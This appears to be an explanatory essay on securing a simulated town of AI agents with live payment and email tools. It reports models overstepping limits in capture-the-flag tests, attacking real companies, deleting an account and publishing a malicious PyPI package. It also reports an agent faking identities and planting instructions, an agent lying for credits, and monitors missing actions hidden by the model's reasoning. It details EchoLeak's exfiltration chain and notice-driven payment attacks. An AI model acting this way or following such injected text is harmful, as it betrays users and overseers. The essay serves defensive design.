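EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs used it to get data out through an image:

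1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its instructions seem to address the human reader and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The email has sections on many everyday topics, such as taking leave. When the employee asks Copilot about one of them, the search is likely to retrieve the email.
3. The instructions lead the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image.
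4. Copilot normally removes links and images that point outside the company, but the filter does not recognise a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser loads images only from approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, so it passes the data on to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to click anything. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers.

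Ravia compares the model to a program that uses its high privileges for someone who has few, which is the confused deputy problem. Ravia recommends guardrails that detect when outside text refers to inside data, a product that Aim Labs sells. A rule about web addresses would need less judgment than these guardrails. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that an agent visit only addresses from trusted sources and none that it constructed itself. Applied to images, this rule would have stopped EchoLeak even though the Teams service was on the approved list, because the model had to construct an address containing the stolen data.

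Similar leaks have appeared since, so fixing one route evidently leaves others open. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack on the same product that combined a prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web vulnerability. United Nations University reports that Varonis researchers found another one-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

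Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the EchoLeak attack. Willison doubts that filters are an adequate substitute, even if they catch 95 percent of attacks. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

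Four months later, Meta published a rule that builds on the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attack | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| What is at risk | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
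| Means of harm | Communicating externally | Communicating externally or changing state |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Require a person's approval or another reliable check |

The trifecta describes data theft, while Meta's Rule of Two also covers harmful actions. For example, a notice could persuade the baker to pay a stranger without any private data leaving the town. Only the Rule of Two covers this attack, and only if the designers count the payment service as a sensitive system.

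That judgment is the rule's weak point. An agent that reads notices and sends email satisfies the rule if its designers consider the mailbox harmless, but it could still cancel Friday's flour order. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent all lesser harms, that people may approve requests without reading them, and that least privilege is still necessary.

Meta's rule is also more flexible than Willison's advice because it lets an agent change its properties during a session. The agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. It must not regain that ability during the session, because any instruction planted in a web page would still be in its prompt.

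Both rules describe a single agent, and a shared world state makes it harder to count which properties each agent has. Almost every agent in the town can change state, because speaking adds a message to the record. Suppose the gardener reads visitors' notices but has no secrets, and the baker has secrets and sends email but never reads notices. Considered alone, each satisfies the Rule of Two, but the gardener can repeat a notice to the baker, which gives the baker all three properties. The designers therefore have to count the gardener's messages as untrusted input to the baker, or apply the rule to the two agents as one.

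## How would a simulated town with live tools be secured?

The designers of a simulated town can protect its live tools only if they know which tools are live. In several tests in 2026, the people running a simulation were wrong about which systems were part of it, and language models broke into the computers of real organisations.

### Simulations with an open internet connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's machine to find hidden information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But an outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

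| Model | What it did | How it explained the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | As part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | As a real company that had agreed to take part |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | As a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised the company and stopped |
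| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it | As a simulation |

In these incidents, the models pursued their assigned task against targets whose owners had never agreed to it. This was not prompt injection, because nobody had planted instructions for the models to find, and the false statement about the internet came from the testers.

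In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, but changed its view after studying the transcripts. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified only 1 percent that way in its reasoning. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

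The incidents suggest that a statement in a prompt can't replace a network limit, but the evidence is less direct than it seems. The prompts described the environment but didn't order the models to stay off the internet, and an order might have worked better.

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents to test whether instructions would stop the models. Opus 4.7 kept acting against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, but in none after a note from the operator prohibited access. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have been far back in the context. But the replays began when the model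 was already on a harmful course, and an early instruction might have kept it from starting.

A network limit doesn't depend on what the model believes or remembers, but it can still fail. In these four cases, it failed because nobody had checked the configuration. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw. The lesson still holds, but someone also has to test the limit itself.

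The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a cyber test so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries. It now requires a reason for giving any cyber test internet access.

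The town's designers should also avoid false or vague statements about what is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that telling the models they had no internet may have made them doubt that the systems they found were real. If the baker's prompt mentions only a simulated town, the baker may treat a real employee of the mill as a character. The prompt should say that the baker's emails reach real people. Anthropic also recommends writing boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.

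An agent also needs a working way to give up. After accidentally making its target unreachable, the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for abandoning it was broken. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to quit, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### Separating the live tools

Agents with live tools can cause trouble even without an attacker or a configuration mistake. In December 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment with open-ended goals, sent mass emails to strangers. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, the organisers responded by adding an instruction to the prompt. The town can do better by combining simulated tools, test accounts and a list of allowed destinations.

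A simulated payment tool accepts the same arguments as the real one and returns the same kind of reply, but changes only the town's record. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has 22 such mock services, including email and a calendar, with 288 tool interfaces in total. The people an agent deals with can also be simulated. In *Memphis* (2026), a language model plays the workers, shops and client, using records of an earlier attempt in the real world. The model is instructed not to invent shops, items or prices. It communicates with the agent only through a server, which also keeps track of time and money.

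A test account is a separate account at a real service, with its own credential. Many payment services have a test mode in which requests succeed but no money moves. If someone connects a test run to the live service by mistake, the service rejects the test credential and returns an error instead of making a payment. For live runs, the town should have its own account with a small prepaid balance. The operator's personal email account would be a poor choice for the baker, since it may also receive password resets for other services.

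The network lets the town's software contact only the destinations on an allowlist. Anthropic now recommends that cyber tests be able to reach only the model's own interface by default, and that testers verify this before every test. The town's allowlist would also include the mail and payment services.

Besides the list, the town needs policy checks on what each request does and who receives it, because one destination can offer both safe and harmful actions. A developer might reasonably allow PyPI so that an agent can install software, but people also publish packages there. An allowed mail service can deliver a message to anyone.

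### From a notice to a payment

Suppose a visitor wants the town's money. In the original town, where all twelve agents have all five tools, an attack could go like this:

1. The visitor posts a notice with a made-up reason for paying a certain account. The world server stores it in the same database as the town's own facts.
2. The gardener calls the tool for reading notices, and the text enters its prompt.
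3. The gardener's model accepts the reason. The gardener has the payment tool, so the attack could succeed here. Suppose it instead passes the request on to the baker.
4. The baker receives the request from a neighbour instead of a stranger, and the baker's software saves it to memory.
5. When the baker next pays for flour, the software retrieves the memory, and the model writes a payment call with the visitor's account number.
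6. The agent program attaches the credential. The payment service accepts it and transfers real money.

The visitor has broken no permission rule. Some of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* are similar. In them, real agents gave unintended access by complying with people who were not their owners.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a research town whose ten agents can search the live internet. The system prompt lists reading and posting on a public billboard among the agents' civic duties. An agent that found a malicious web page could therefore post its contents on the billboard, where all the others are expected to read them.

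### Redesigning the record and the tools

In the redesigned town, the baker keeps the email tool, and another of the twelve agents, the town clerk, becomes the only one that can pay. The baker records each order, and the clerk decides when to pay it. The world server controls each field separately:

| Field | Who may write it | Who may read it | Data label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a notice | The visitor who posts it | The ten agents without live tools | Untrusted, public |
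| Author and time of a notice | The world server | Everyone | Trusted, public |
| Message between agents | The speaker | The recipient, within the limits below | Untrusted if the speaker has read untrusted text |
| Agent's memory | That agent's software | That agent | Same as the text it came from |
| Mill's price | The mill, through its own login | Everyone | Trusted as that mill's price, public |
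| Mill's account number | The operator | The payment check | Trusted, secret |
| Flour order | The baker | The clerk and the mill | Mill trusted, quantity possibly untrusted |
| Payment log | The world server, which can only add entries | The operator and the clerk | Trusted, secret |

The credentials aren't in the table because a credential broker keeps them outside the record.

The baker and the clerk never see untrusted free text. If they need information from a notice or a neighbour's message, a quarantined model reads it and returns either a number or a choice from a fixed list. That answer is still untrusted. For these two agents, the tool for reading notices returns only such answers, along with the notice's author and time.

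The change in authority is easy to count. Each agent that holds a tool makes one agent-tool pair:

| | Original town | Redesigned town |
|---|---|---|
| Tools within the simulation | 12 × 3 = 36 | 12 × 3 = 36 |
| Live tools | 12 × 2 = 24 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **All pairs** | 60 | 38 |

The total number of agent-tool pairs falls by 37 percent, but the number that reach outside falls by 92 percent. The second figure matters more because a visitor who fools an agent without live tools can't directly make it spend money or write to a stranger. Emergence World's ten agents and more than 120 tools make over 1,200 pairs. Ordinary code there blocks some tools unless the agent is in the right place or has a partner's consent, so an agent can't get past the check by arguing, though it can still walk to the right place.

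Having fewer live pairs also limits the damage if many agents fail at once. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a single feature of a shared environment could make many agents misbehave together. In the original town, one persuasive notice could lead to twelve payments.

The count leaves out indirect authority. All eleven other agents can try to talk the baker into sending an email, and eleven can likewise try to talk the clerk into paying. That makes 22 indirect routes to a live tool, as many as the direct pairs that the redesign removed. The limits on messages are meant to narrow these routes. The count also treats a right to pay anyone any amount the same as a right to pay three mills up to $100 a week.

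### The same notice in the redesigned town

The visitor posts the same notice again. The table shows what stops the attack at each step, assuming that every earlier control has failed.

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| The notice enters the record | Write permissions let the visitor add a notice but not change a price or an account number |
| The gardener reads it and tries to pay | The gardener has no payment tool, so the server refuses the call |
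| The gardener repeats the request to the clerk | The message carries an untrusted label, so the clerk's software withholds the text |
| The clerk's software saves the request | The entry keeps its untrusted label, so the software doesn't put its text in the clerk's prompt |
| The clerk tries to pay the visitor | The policy check finds that the account is not on the operator's list |
| The call reaches the credential broker | The broker adds a key only to calls that passed the policy check |

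Visitors are supposed to be able to post, so the write permissions allow the notice on the board but prevent it from becoming one of the town's own facts. The policy check is the most important control because it would stop this payment even if the notice had fooled every agent in town. The check depends on the operator's list, so an attacker might next contact the operator and pretend to be the mill.

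Email is harder to protect this way. The baker can email only approved mills, but a fooled baker could still cancel Friday's flour order.

### A false price

Now suppose the visitor posts only a claim that the price of flour will double next week. A sack costs $12, the baker normally orders four a week, and the town's rules let the baker spend up to $100 a week at approved mills.

1. The server accepts the notice as a visitor's claim. The mill's own price stays at $12.
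2. Following market news is part of the baker's job, so its software extracts the predicted price. The baker receives the number 24, marked as untrusted.
3. The baker orders eight sacks now instead of four, which would be sensible if the news were true.
4. The policy check passes. The mill is approved, the price is the mill's own, and the total is $96.
5. The clerk pays the right mill the right amount for flour that the baker really ordered.

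The town has spent $48 more than it needed to that week. It still has the flour, so it probably loses only what spoils, and the visitor gains nothing without a stake in the mill. Barring untrusted numbers from affecting orders would prevent even this overspending, but it would also prevent the town from using true price news from untrusted sources.

A false price from the mill itself would do more harm. The mill may write its own price, so if it enters $24, four sacks cost $96 and every check passes. The designers could require a person to approve any increase of more than 15 percent. A patient mill could then raise its price by 15 percent a week, which would bring it to

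$$12 \times 1.15^5 \approx 24.14$$

dollars after five weeks without anyone being asked. The rule should therefore compare each new price with the last one that a person approved.

Reviewing every price change by hand may take an operator little work. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town of 100 agents in which only business owners could set prices. In a typical run of two simulated weeks, agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 tool calls. But agents running on another model might change prices more often, because swapping the model changed every outcome the researchers measured.

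Regmi and colleagues also recorded every payment and confirmed that the total amount of money matched the agents' balances at all 41,328 checks. Such a ledger is good for catching accounting errors, but it wouldn't catch an inflated price, because overpaying the mill moves money out of the town's account without changing the total.

A ledger can expose lies about the facts it records. In Emergence World, one agent told others that it was dying and begged for a credit while it held about 15 credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed such lies by comparing agents' claims with recorded balances, but they had no records for checking 17 other suspicious claims. There would also be no record for checking a prediction about next week's flour price.

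### What the redesign costs

The redesign makes the town less realistic as a society, because the baker and the clerk can't chat freely with their neighbours and ten residents can't spend real money. Researchers who want to study how a rumour reaches a resident who can make payments couldn't do so under these restrictions. They would do better to restore free conversation and simulate the payments. The drawback is that a simulated mill can behave only in ways that its designers anticipated or its model can generate. Akkil and colleagues argue that live information exposes agents to events that no experimenter planned, though they also allow researchers to switch it off.

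The town also becomes slower because all payments wait for one clerk, extracting facts from notices takes extra model calls, and some decisions wait for a person. In a fully simulated run, the server can stop the town's clock during these delays, as Memphis does while its model works out what happens next. The server can't pause a real mill, so a live order could arrive too late.

How much autonomy the agents lose depends on how often a person has to step in. Akkil and colleagues object that continuous human oversight limits a system to human speed and removes the autonomy that made agents attractive. They don't measure this loss, and the town doesn't need continuous oversight. Its agents can talk, move and place ordinary orders on their own, while the operator decides on new suppliers and large price increases.

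### Testing the town

Before testing the agents, the designers should test the boundary. They can run a script inside each agent's environment that tries to contact an address that isn't on the allowed list, and the connection should fail. Anthropic also recommends having the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access.

A script can then replace the models and try each of the 22 removed agent-tool pairs, a payment to an unknown account, and a purchase above the weekly limit. Every attempt should fail because ordinary code makes the decision, so any success means there is a mistake in the code or the rules.

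Tests with the real models should use simulated versions of the live tools. In VibeLifeBench, testers can silently place a phishing email in an agent's inbox, and ordinary checks inspect the final state rather than the agent's report. The town's testers could likewise plant notices that contain commands, notices that give false prices, and harmless notices. They should measure unwanted payments, wasted flour and how often the bakery still gets what it needs. The attackers should know the design and adjust their notices after each failure.

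If no attack succeeds in $n$ independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. For example, 300 failed attacks in a row would be consistent with a success rate of 1 percent. They would also provide little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody tried.

The agents may also behave differently if they notice that a test is simulated. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Unlike the scripted tests, such a test could exaggerate the danger, or understate it if a model behaves well because it suspects a test.

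During live runs, a monitor should judge the agents' tool calls separately from their explanations. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the monitor wasn't shown that reasoning, it flagged about half. The designers could also start with a prepaid balance of $100, so that an attack they didn't test for can't cost more than that unless someone adds money.
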